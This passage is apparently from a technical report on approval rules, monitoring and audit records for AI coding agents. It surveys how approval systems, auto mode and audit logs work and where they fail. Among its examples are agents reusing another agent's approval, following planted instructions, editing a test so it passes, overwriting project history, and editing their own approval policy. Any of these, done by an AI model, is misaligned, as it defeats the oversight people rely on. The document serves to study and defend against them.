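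Rules that depend on past actions can break when a tool fails or responds late. Suppose the issue tracker posts the agent's comment but its confirmation gets lost. The harness then has no record of whether the call succeeded, and the agent may try again. APPA counts an action as done only when the tool reports success, so a rule that allows only one comment would permit the second. A test can reproduce this by dropping the tracker's confirmation. One remedy is to give each request a unique number so that the tracker can recognise and ignore a repeat.

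Handovers between agents can lose labels. If a subagent reads the settings file and returns a summary, the main agent may post that summary without having opened the file. The tester can put a fake password in the file and check whether the restriction stays with the summary. A subagent also has to start with the main agent's labels, or the main agent could remove a restriction by handing private text to a new subagent. Compaction needs the same test, because a shortened history can still contain the secret.

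### What the check needs from the record

To apply these rules during a run or afterwards, a checker needs three kinds of information about the calls:

- The order of the calls, including refused and failed ones. In the state machine's example run, the post in step 3 was a breach only because the agent had read the settings file in step 2.
- The origin of each input. If the record contains only the text of a comment, an auditor may recognise a copied password but not a paraphrase of a private document.
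- The parent of each call, meaning the call or agent that started it. Without this link, a subagent's reading of the file and the main agent's comment would look unrelated.

In their survey of execution provenance, Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph that links data to the steps that produced and used it. In the example, an auditor could start at the comment and follow the links back through the subagent's summary to the settings file. The links show only that the file could have influenced the comment, so the auditor would still have to compare the two.

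## Approval rules for commands and changes

Sequence rules are usually part of a wider approval policy. The harness allows an action, refuses it or holds it for review based on the tool call and its arguments, the context (the user's request, the earlier steps and the state of the files) and the current version of the policy. It should store that version with each decision. Otherwise, if a team tightens its policy in May, an auditor in June may mistake an action permitted in April for a breach.

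### A policy for the CSV import

The most useful things to know about an action are whether the team can undo it, how far its effects reach, whether it exposes private data, and whether it alters tests, build files or the policy itself. For the contact-list service, a policy might look like this:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Reach | Private data? | Alters tests, build files or policy? | Decision |
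|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read issue 42 | Nothing to undo | Issue tracker | No | No | Allow |
| Edit `import_contacts` | Yes | Project | No | No | Allow |
| Run the tests without network access | Yes | Sandbox | No | No | Allow |
| Install a new package | Not what its installation script did | Developer's machine | Possibly | Yes, the dependency list | Review |
| Edit the email test | Yes | Project | No | Yes, a test | Review |
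| Comment on issue 42 | Not once someone has read it | Public | Possibly | No | Allow if the agent has read nothing private, otherwise review |
| Delete `contacts.db` | Only from a backup | All users | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Edit the approval policy | Yes | All later actions | No | Yes, the policy | Refuse |

If several rules match an action, the strictest should apply. The edit to the email test needs a review even though it is easy to undo, because someone has to notice the edit before they can undo it.

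An agent that can edit its own approval policy can give itself permission for anything else. Settings files that come with a project are also risky, because anyone who contributes to the project may be able to change them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings cannot turn off permission checks. If they specify the mode that bypasses the checks, the session starts in manual mode instead.

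### What an approval covers

Suppose the agent asks to run `pytest`, which runs the project's tests, and a subagent edits one of the test files before the developer responds. If the developer then approves the request, the harness runs code the developer has never seen, even though the command hasn't changed.

To prevent this, the harness can store four things with each approval and compare them with the situation just before the command runs:

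- The exact arguments. Approval to install version 2.3.0 of a package does not cover version 2.4.0.
- The state of the files that the command uses, stored as hashes. If one of them has changed, the harness asks again.
- An expiry time, so that an approval from Monday does not apply to the same request on Friday.
- The approver, along with the agent and session that made the request. This stops a subagent from using the main agent's approval.

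File state is the hardest of these to get right, because the harness may not be able to determine which files a command will use. It could hash the whole project, but then any edit would cancel every open approval.

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, built a token that ties an approval to most of these details, but not to file state. In tests on Claude Code, the token stopped one agent from using another's approval. It did not stop approved commands from doing more than their text suggests. For example, a developer might approve `git commit`, which saves selected changes to the project's history, without knowing that a project hook adds all other changed files to the commit. Hashes would not help if the hook was already there at the time of approval. The paper is a working draft, and its test environments were designed to expose such failures, so it is evidence that they can happen but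 not of how often they do.

### Descriptions, commands and effects

An approval prompt may include the agent's description of a command, such as "Check the import with a sample file". This description may not match the command that the harness runs, either because the agent made a mistake or because it followed an injected instruction. The prompt therefore has to show the exact command, and the developer's approval has to apply to that command rather than to the description.

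A reviewer who sees the exact command may still learn little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Long commands are also hard to judge. In 52 real coding sessions that *Aegis OS* (2026) analysed, 39% of the 11,070 shell commands combined several commands or contained a short program. Approving all 11,070 by hand would have meant about 213 decisions per session.

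One remedy is to run the command first and decide afterwards whether to keep the result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access and records its effects.
3. It gives a language model a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any credentials the command read.
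4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and shows the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

To test Caper, the researchers hid harmful code in tools that users asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper reduced this to 7.8% and blocked the necessary command in 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous tasks.

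The advantage was smaller on SABER, a broader benchmark of risky coding tasks, where harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%. Wu and colleagues note that neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to Caper, for example with code that detects the sandbox or waits before doing harm. Caper also cannot undo effects outside the container, so commands that must change a remote system need a different check.

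### Fixed rules and the Aegis experiment

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source approval system that checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules before they run. (It is unrelated to Aegis OS.) Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including nested data, and compares it with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database attacks and paths to credential files. It then applies the team's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for review.

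When Aegis holds a call, the agent pauses. The reviewer can see the call's full arguments and the reasons for the alarm, and has five minutes to respond. A team that sets a time limit like this should treat no response as a refusal.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that the researchers compiled from known techniques. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries with an OR condition, which resembles a common attack. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a model typically takes to respond.

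With no misses in 48 attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. It may be higher for other kinds of attack, since six of the seven categories in the test had their own detection patterns. Nian and colleagues cite the results as evidence that such checks are practical, but two of them also worked on Aegis, so an independent test would be valuable.

A team whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 120 false alarms at this rate. This estimate is based on only six false alarms, so the true number could plausibly be from about 55 to 260. Reviewing 120 alarms at one minute each would take two hours a day. If the agents also made ten dangerous calls and Aegis caught them all, only one alarm in 13 would be real.

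Stricter rules can block many more harmless calls. With its default settings, the system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 277 of 280 attacks and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless calls. One of the three missed attacks used `env`, which the system correctly classified as read-only. However, `env` prints environment variables, which often include passwords. The strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks but also blocked 36% of the harmless calls.

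Aegis also cannot check actions that bypass it. If an agent runs a script that contacts a server, Aegis checks the command that starts the script but not the connection.

### How carefully people review

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that they are careless, because most requests are harmless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are evidently willing to object when a decision seems worth their attention.

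Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a prepared environment. At some point, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were, who had little to lose because the code was not theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The decline is still consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research that found this effect with security warnings. It adds that requests from coding agents require people to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task.

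Independent evidence on approval prompts is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Such standing permissions can be much broader than users realise. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created one for shell commands. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` effectively allows any command, because a Python program can run others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what an agent can do. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each permission to a specific boundary, which reduces prompts without giving unlimited access to a tool.

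### Approval by a model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that checks the agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

As Anthropic describes the design, fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a further check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again in more detail. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

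The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the model, and instructions planted in a file do not reach it directly. The drawback is that this input does not always show where details came from. If the agent cancels job 123, for example, the model cannot check whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

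In the CSV example, these rules would let the agent edit the email test without review because the test is inside the project. Anthropic justifies this by saying that people can review such edits later through version control, so someone has to catch the change before the merge.

On Anthropic's data, the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

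Researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich tested Claude Code's auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or canceling jobs. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81.0%) and stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). A language model judged which actions were acceptable, with some human verification.

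| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% of 1,053 | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11.0% of 1,053 | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Anthropic's internal use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 | besthub.dev |
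| Auto mode | Harm hidden in tools | 62.7% of 102 tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of 102 | Wu and colleagues |
| Caper (a model with a report of effects) | Harm hidden in tools | 7.8% of 102 tasks ended in harm | 1.0% of 102 | Wu and colleagues |
| Aegis (fixed rules) | Known attack techniques | 0% of 48 | 1.2% of 500 | Yuan and colleagues |

Auto mode missed 11% of obviously dangerous commands, but up to 81% when the danger depended on the user's intent or on code the model never examined. The miss rate therefore depends at least as much on the test as on the approver, so Aegis's perfect score does not show that fixed rules are better than models.

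Anthropic's other evidence for auto mode is less conclusive. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different tasks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of the result.

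Fixed rules are fast and always give the same answer, so an auditor can reproduce a decision from the record. They suit actions that a team never wants, such as deleting the club's database, but they cannot determine what a user meant. A model can compare an action with the request and does not tire, but it sometimes mistakes a vague request for permission. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

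People can clear up this uncertainty because they know what they want. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people are more useful when they make a few important decisions than when they check hundreds of commands. Asking them to recheck everything a model allows would probably add little, because in the experiment with paid testers, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. A plan is only a description, so the harness still has to check the actions that follow.

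*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, a system that checks sequences of actions, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and uses a language model only for unclear cases. It reportedly stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

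### Approval before a merge

Merge approval determines whether an agent's changes become part of the shared project. It comes too late to undo a password leak or the effects of an installation script, but it can still catch the edited email test.

On GitHub, a team can assign owners to important files in a list called `CODEOWNERS`:

```
/tests/            @maria
/requirements.txt  @maria
/.github/          @maria
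/.claude/          @maria
```

These lines cover the tests, the dependency list, the automated build and the agent's settings. If the team requires approval from code owners, GitHub will not merge a change to any of these files until Maria approves it. GitHub reads the list of code owners from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request cannot alter the rules for its own approval. The team can also have GitHub cancel an approval when new commits arrive, so that the approval applies only to the version the reviewer read.

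GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but if an agent has its own account, GitHub may treat the agent as the author and accept an approval from the developer who gave it the task. A team that wants an independent review should count that developer as an author too and require approval from someone else. A review by a second agent working for the same developer should not count as independent either.

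Automatic approval of commands may increase the work at this stage. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though more active teams may have been more likely to adopt it.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether reviewers become less careful with experience. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the AIDev collection. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

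The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell during this period, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either. Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because comments declined as approvals rose. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality. The longer waits may reflect a growing backlog.

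The study suggests rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, but it did not test either measure. A team could measure its reviewers' attention more directly by adapting Anthropic's experiment. The team would occasionally submit a pull request with a known fault, make sure nobody can merge it, and count how many reviewers notice the fault.

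## What a complete execution record contains

Whether an execution record is complete depends on the questions an auditor has to answer. No record can hold everything about a run, and even a very long one can lack a detail the auditor needs. A developer who wants to know why a CSV import failed may need only one command and its output. An auditor who asks whether the agent installed a package without permission also needs the policy in force at the time, the reviewer's decision and the exact version of the package. An approval is useful to the auditor only if the record shows what the reviewer approved and when.

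### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* is the context in which it happened, *ν* is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* is the protection of the record against changes. Each part depends on a different condition.

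| Condition | Auditor's question | Example from the CSV run |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Which package and version did the agent install? |
| Coverage of the run's phases | In what context? | Had a reviewer refused an earlier request? |
| Checkable policy | Does the record show whether the action followed the rules? | Did a reviewer approve the package before the agent installed it? |
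| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | Did the package name come from the developer, the agent or issue 42? |
| Intact evidence | Can the auditor trust the record? | Could someone have altered the entry afterwards? |

A record can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, the auditor cannot tell what the agent asked for or what it got back. If a subagent uses a skill that calls an outside service and the log names only the subagent, the auditor knows which agent made the call but cannot trace it to the main agent that handed over the task.

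Intact evidence matters for all the other conditions, because an auditor can't rely on entries that someone may have edited. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. To check whether the agent followed a policy, the auditor also needs to be able to recover its actions and their context. Responsibility is a separate matter, since an auditor may be able to prove a breach without knowing who caused it.

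Nian and colleagues argue that other candidates for a sixth condition either belong to one of the five or, like privacy, only limit how a team collects evidence, but they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. Their conditions apply only to rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and not to rules that require more judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

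They compared 11 earlier works with the five conditions and found that none covered all of them. Coverage of phases and protection against changes were the most neglected. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident records in their survey of 71 works.

### Which fields to store

For a coding agent, the conditions lead to a fairly concrete list of fields.

| Fields | Why an auditor needs them |
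|---|---|
| Run, step and parent identifiers, with times | To put the steps in order and link a subagent's work to the call that started it |
| Model, harness and configuration versions | To find out which tools and settings were active and whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Origin of each input | To distinguish the developer's instructions from text in an issue, a web page or a tool's reply |
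| Exact command, directory, exit status and output | To establish what ran, where it ran, whether it succeeded and what the agent learned from it |
| File hashes before and after, with the diff | To identify the exact file versions and find edits that the agent later undid |
| Network destinations | To find out where data may have gone |
| Policy version, decision and approver | To check whether the action had permission when it ran |
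| Retries, failures and handovers | To find out what the agent tried first and which work it passed on |

The auditor needs the working directory as well as the command, because `rm -r data` deletes different files depending on where it runs. When a program finishes, it returns a number called the exit status, usually zero for success. But `pytest || true` returns zero even if the tests fail, so the auditor needs the output too.

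Hashes can also reveal gaps in the record. If a file's hash before step 5 differs from its hash after step 3, and no entry in between mentions the file, then something changed it without leaving an entry, perhaps a background program or a subagent. A diff of step 5 alone would not show that change.

Recording the origin of each input matters most when an agent follows planted instructions. In the credential leak that Chen and colleagues describe, this field would let an auditor trace the calls back to the issue that caused them. The record still needs a list of steps as well as sources. Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can rest on the same evidence, so the evidence alone does not show how the agent worked.

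### A sample entry, and the same entry without its approval

In this version of the CSV run, the agent first asks to install a package without specifying a version, and Maria refuses. It then asks for version 2.3.0, and she approves. The entry for the second attempt could look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "csv-import-1",
  "step": "2.2",
  "parent": "developer-request-1",
  "retry_of": "2.1",
  "handover_to": null,
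  "started": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
  "ended": "2026-10-05T09:14:12Z",
  "agent": "main",
  "versions": {
    "model": "model-a-2026-09",
    "harness": "3.2.0",
    "settings": "sha256:51c0..."
  },
  "inputs": [
    {"origin": "developer request", "trusted": true},
    {"origin": "issue 42", "trusted": false},
    {"origin": "refusal of step 2.1", "trusted": true}
  ],
  "command": "echo 'example-csv==2.3.0' >> requirements.txt && pip install -r requirements.txt",
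  "directory": "/work/contacts",
  "exit_status": 0,
  "output": "Successfully installed example-csv-2.3.0",
  "files": [
    {
      "path": "requirements.txt",
      "before": "sha256:9a1f...",
      "after": "sha256:c07e...",
      "diff": "+example-csv==2.3.0"
    }
  ],
  "network": ["pypi.org", "files.pythonhosted.org"],
  "policy": {"version": 7, "rule": "new package", "decision": "review"},
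  "approval": {
    "by": "maria",
    "result": "approved",
    "time": "2026-10-05T09:13:58Z"
  }
}
```

The dots stand for the rest of each hash. A real entry would also list the files that the package added outside the project.

The team requires a reviewer to approve a new package before the agent installs it. This entry records that Maria approved the command nine seconds before it started, so an auditor can confirm that the agent followed the rule.

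Without the `approval` field, the entry would still show that the policy called for a review and that the command ran. But the auditor could not tell whether Maria approved the command, which would comply with the rule, or a fault in the harness let it run without waiting for her, which would violate the rule. Assuming that she approved it because the harness is supposed to wait would be circular, since the audit is meant to check whether the harness did wait.

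An empty field is different from a missing one. If the harness always writes the `approval` field, an entry with `"approval": null` shows that nobody approved the command, and the auditor can report a violation.

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Take a rule *π* and let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide it. Let *S* be the steps that could supply evidence, including approval steps, and let *R*(*s*) be the fields that the record *L* contains about step *s*. If *S* is not empty and some field *f* in *F* satisfies

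*f* ∉ *R*(*s*) for every *s* ∈ *S*,

then *π*(*L*) = ⊥, where ⊥ means "undecidable from the record". In words, if a field that the rule requires is missing from every step that could supply it, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule. The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in *F* to appear somewhere in the combined evidence, and *f* does not.

Nian and colleagues don't claim that this is a deep result, but it means that logging more events does not help if they all lack the same necessary field. For example, a million entries that don't record an approver can't be used to answer any question about approval.

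The reverse does not hold, because a field can be present for one step and missing for another. Suppose a rule requires approval for both the edited email test and the package, but the record identifies an approver only for the test. The approver field appears in the evidence, so the proposition no longer applies, but the auditor still can't tell whether anyone approved the package.

Investigators can sometimes use other evidence to fill some of the gaps in a record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses a secret key to slightly adjust each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it scored between 21.5% and 24.5% on agent-level attribution, while other methods scored at most 4.2%. Knowing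 which agent wrote a passage may help assign responsibility, but it would not show whether Maria approved a command.

### Measuring what the record covers

Nian and colleagues define several measures of how complete a record is. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions

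Record fidelity concerns only the actions that do appear. For each one, the auditor divides the number of required fields that the record contains by the number needed to reconstruct the action's effect, then averages the results:

record fidelity = average of (required fields recovered / required fields)

Suppose a run has 40 relevant actions and the record contains 36 of them. Action coverage is 36 / 40 = 0.90. If each action requires ten fields and the 36 entries contain seven of them on average, record fidelity is 7 / 10 = 0.70. The record then has 252 of the 400 fields needed for a full reconstruction, or 63%. Calculating this percentage takes both measures, because fidelity is averaged over only the 36 recorded actions.

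A log that lists only the names of the tools an agent called could score 1.00 on coverage and close to zero on fidelity. Another log might describe a few actions in full and omit the rest.

Phase coverage measures how much of the run's structure the record shows. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind, such as a series of retries. It counts as observed if the auditor can infer from the record both that it happened and what kind of phase it was:

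phase coverage = observed phases / all phases

If a run has ten phases and the record omits one, phase coverage is 0.90 whether the missing phase contained one step or 1,000. Nian and colleagues therefore add a second measure, gap burden, which is the total length of the missing phases in steps or in time. To calculate phase coverage, the auditor also needs to know which phases took place. If the record contains no retries, the agent may not have made any, or the harness may not have logged them. Markers at the start and end of each phase would help the auditor tell these cases apart.

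Action coverage has the same problem. An auditor cannot tell from a record of 36 actions that the agent took 40. The total has to come from a second source, such as the operating system's log, or from a test run in which the team knows every action in advance.

Averages can also hide the gaps that matter most. A fidelity of 0.70 could mean that every entry lacks the same three fields. If the approver is one of them, no approval rule can be decided from the record. Nian and colleagues measure this separately as the share of a team's rules that can be decided from the record. Similarly, with a coverage of 0.90, the four missing actions matter more if they are uploads to an unknown server than if they are file searches.

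In their definition, a run is auditable if each measure reaches a threshold the team chooses, but they don't say how to choose it. For actions with serious consequences, such as deleting data or installing packages, a team would do better to require the record to include every action and every field than to accept a good average.

### Three published formats

Developers of monitoring tools have started to agree on common names for some of these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for monitoring software. It describes each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and often a parent span.

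For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the tool's name, but the only field they always require, as of April 2026, is the type of operation. A tool's arguments and results are optional, and software that follows the conventions should leave them out unless the user turns them on, because they may be large or contain sensitive information. The default record of the package installation might show little more than that the agent used its shell for five seconds. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the arguments and results separately, with stricter access, and keeping a reference to them in the span.

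OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's identity and version, the model and the conversation, but none for approvals. These conventions are still in development. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not published an official release there by August 21.

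*AgentTrace* (2026) presents a Python package that adds logging to an agent without changing the agent's code. Each event has a unique identifier, a time, trace and span identifiers, and a label that marks it as cognitive, operational or contextual. The package writes events to a local file and can also send them to an OpenTelemetry system, falling back to the local file if the connection fails. Each event's details go in its body, and the fields common to all events do not include an approval. Wang and colleagues classify the work as a workshop poster outside the formal proceedings, so it is an early proposal.

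*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed specifically for audits. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, but it is not a standard itself. The draft expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

| Field | OpenTelemetry's conventions | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | Optional | Hash only |
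| Output | Optional, for successful calls | Hash only |
| Exit status | Type of error, if any | General outcome, such as success or failure |
| Working directory | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| File hashes before and after | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Policy decision | No dedicated field | Outcome, with an optional reference to the policy |
| Approver | No dedicated field | Optional field for a person who intervened |

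Sharif's draft usefully requires every entry to show whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. A log written entirely afterwards can't prove that a policy check came before the action. The draft therefore requires the recorder to log a refusal before the action could have happened.

The draft's rule for protecting personal data also limits audits of coding agents. It forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record and allows only their hashes. An auditor can check whether the agent ran a particular command by hashing that command and comparing, but cannot read from the record what the agent ran. Hashes also protect short inputs, such as email addresses, poorly, because anyone who guesses the input can confirm it the same way. Teams that need the original content have to keep it in a separate system.

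An auditor also has to be careful with the word "approve" in this format, because it can refer to the agent's own decision. In the draft's sample log, a payment agent transfers £500 after its own decision is logged as "approve" with a confidence of 0.97, and no person appears in the log.

A team could start from any of these formats, but would have to add fields for directories and file changes and make the approver field required. Shared field names would still help, because an auditor could combine records from several tools without first working out what each field means.

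### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text can explain things that the actions do not. For example, OpenAI learned from GPT-5.2's reasoning that the model had remembered the Django option `edit_only`.

In the CSV run, the edit to the email test looks the same whether the agent interpreted issue 42 as a change to the rule or edited the test only to make it pass. The agent's reasoning might help the team decide whether to write clearer instructions or restrict access to the tests, so it is worth keeping, with a link to the tool call that followed.

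But reasoning text cannot replace a record of actions, because it shows only what the model wrote. An agent can write that it will run the tests and then not run them. The text may also give an incomplete or wrong account of why the model chose an action, and an auditor usually cannot check this independently. Some companies provide only a summary of their models' reasoning. To establish which command ran or who approved it, the auditor needs evidence from the harness, the operating system or the service that received the request.

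A persuasive explanation can also mislead the auditor, as happened to a model that checked transcripts in *ImpossibleBench*, so it is safer to establish what the agent did before reading its reasoning.

Sharif's format can store a hash of the reasoning. If someone later produces the text, the hash can confirm that it is the original, but a reader can't learn the reasoning from the hash alone. The full text needs the same access limits as tool output, because a model may repeat a password it has read in its reasoning.

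### Re-reading a run and re-executing it

Developers use "replay" for both reading a stored run's events in order and executing the run again. Reading the events has no side effects and always gives the same result, but the reader can't answer a question if the record lacks the necessary fields.

Re-executing can produce new evidence. For example, an auditor could restore the project as it was before the agent edited the email test and run the original test on the new code. If the test fails because the import accepts contacts without an email address, the edit concealed a real fault. To do this, the auditor needs the stored file contents, because a hash can only confirm that a restored file is the right one. They also need the same package versions and a sandbox that keeps the commands away from live systems.

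Running the whole agent again is less reliable, because the model may make different choices. Developers can send a model a seed, a number that controls its random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The model, the issue or the package registry may also have changed since the original run. If the agent has access to live systems, it could post a second comment or delete more data. An auditor can avoid these side effects by giving the model the stored results instead of calling the tools, but this stops working once the model makes a call with no stored result.

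Repeated runs are more useful for estimating how often an agent does something. If the agent edited the email test in 14 of 20 new runs, the team should expect the problem to return. If it never did so in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Even then, the diff from the original run would prove that the agent edited the test that time.

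## Capturing the record and protecting it from change

No single program can supply every field in the sample entry. The harness has the command and Maria's approval, but not the servers that the package's installation script contacted. A team therefore has to combine several sources. It also has to stop anyone, including the agent, from changing the evidence unnoticed.

### Six places to capture evidence

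Suppose the agent is working on issue 42 and tests its CSV import by running `python3 check_import.py`. The harness can log this command and its output. The operating system can log that Python started `iconv`, read `upload.csv`, wrote `contacts.csv` and made a connection to an outside server that the harness's log omits. The operating system's log doesn't include the issue the agent was working on.

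| Place | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness hooks | Tool, arguments, session and often the result | What a command does internally, and anything done outside the harness |
| Operating-system events | Processes, opened files and network connections | Which agent or request was behind them, and effects on other machines |
| Network proxy | Destinations and, if it can decrypt the traffic, contents | Local changes, and traffic that bypasses the proxy |
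| Workspace snapshots | Files that differ between two moments | Reads, changes undone in between, and files outside the workspace |
| Version control | Committed changes, with a time and a stated author | Uncommitted and ignored files, and commits that someone removed from the history |
| Logs of the services called | Requests that reached the service and what they changed | Local work and, if the agent uses a developer's account, who acted |

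Service logs are valuable because the agent usually can't change them. In the CSV run, the issue tracker's log can show that the agent's comment on issue 42 was posted, even if the transcript is lost. But if the agent posts through the developer's account, the comment will appear in the log under the developer's name.

### Hooks on 1,100 machines

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which sells search and security software, recorded the activity of its developers' coding agents. The code editor Cursor can run a script at set points, such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Elastic's script writes one line per event to a local file, and another program sends the lines to a central database. In the first two months after a rollout in May, Elastic collected over 13 million tool-call events from more than 1,100 machines.

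The data showed that some of the company's assumptions were wrong. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They connected to more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each. Agents also often read settings files containing passwords, because connection details are stored there. A single read of such a file is therefore a poor warning sign, but a sudden rise in reads outside the project is worth checking.

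Hooks can fail without anyone noticing. Cursor never ran scripts whose path contained a space, and it read its hook settings only at startup, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success on machines that were collecting nothing. The hook script approves every action before writing to the log, so a logging fault can't delay a developer but leaves the action out of the record.

A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on macOS the owner of the local log can edit it before another program sends it. Elastic recommends comparing the log with a separate inventory of installed agents to find active machines that send no events. This comparison can't detect individual lines missing from the log of a machine that still sends events.

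### Observed and inferred file changes

A hook that logs a shell command leaves open which files the command changed. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe a research assistant that fills this gap by comparing its working folder before and after each command. It logs the hash of each changed file and labels the link between the file and the step:

- Observed: the agent's tool named the file, or the comparison found a change that no neighbouring step could account for.
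- Inferred: the comparison found a change, but a neighbouring step could also have made it.
- Declared: only the model claimed the link. The application never upgrades this label.

For example, if the agent runs two scripts in quick succession and `contacts.csv` changes before the first comparison, either script could have changed it. The link between the change and either script is then only inferred, so an auditor should look for other evidence before blaming one.

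The comparison relies on file sizes and modification times, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. It can also miss changes made by a command that finishes before the first scan of the folder does. The log omits the versions of Python and its packages, which an auditor would need to rerun a step. Brueckner and colleagues evaluated the assistant's research output but did not evaluate the accuracy of these labels.

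### Linking a command to its processes

AgentSight and ExecWeave both link the agent's record of a run to operating system events, but ExecWeave is more conservative in linking them.

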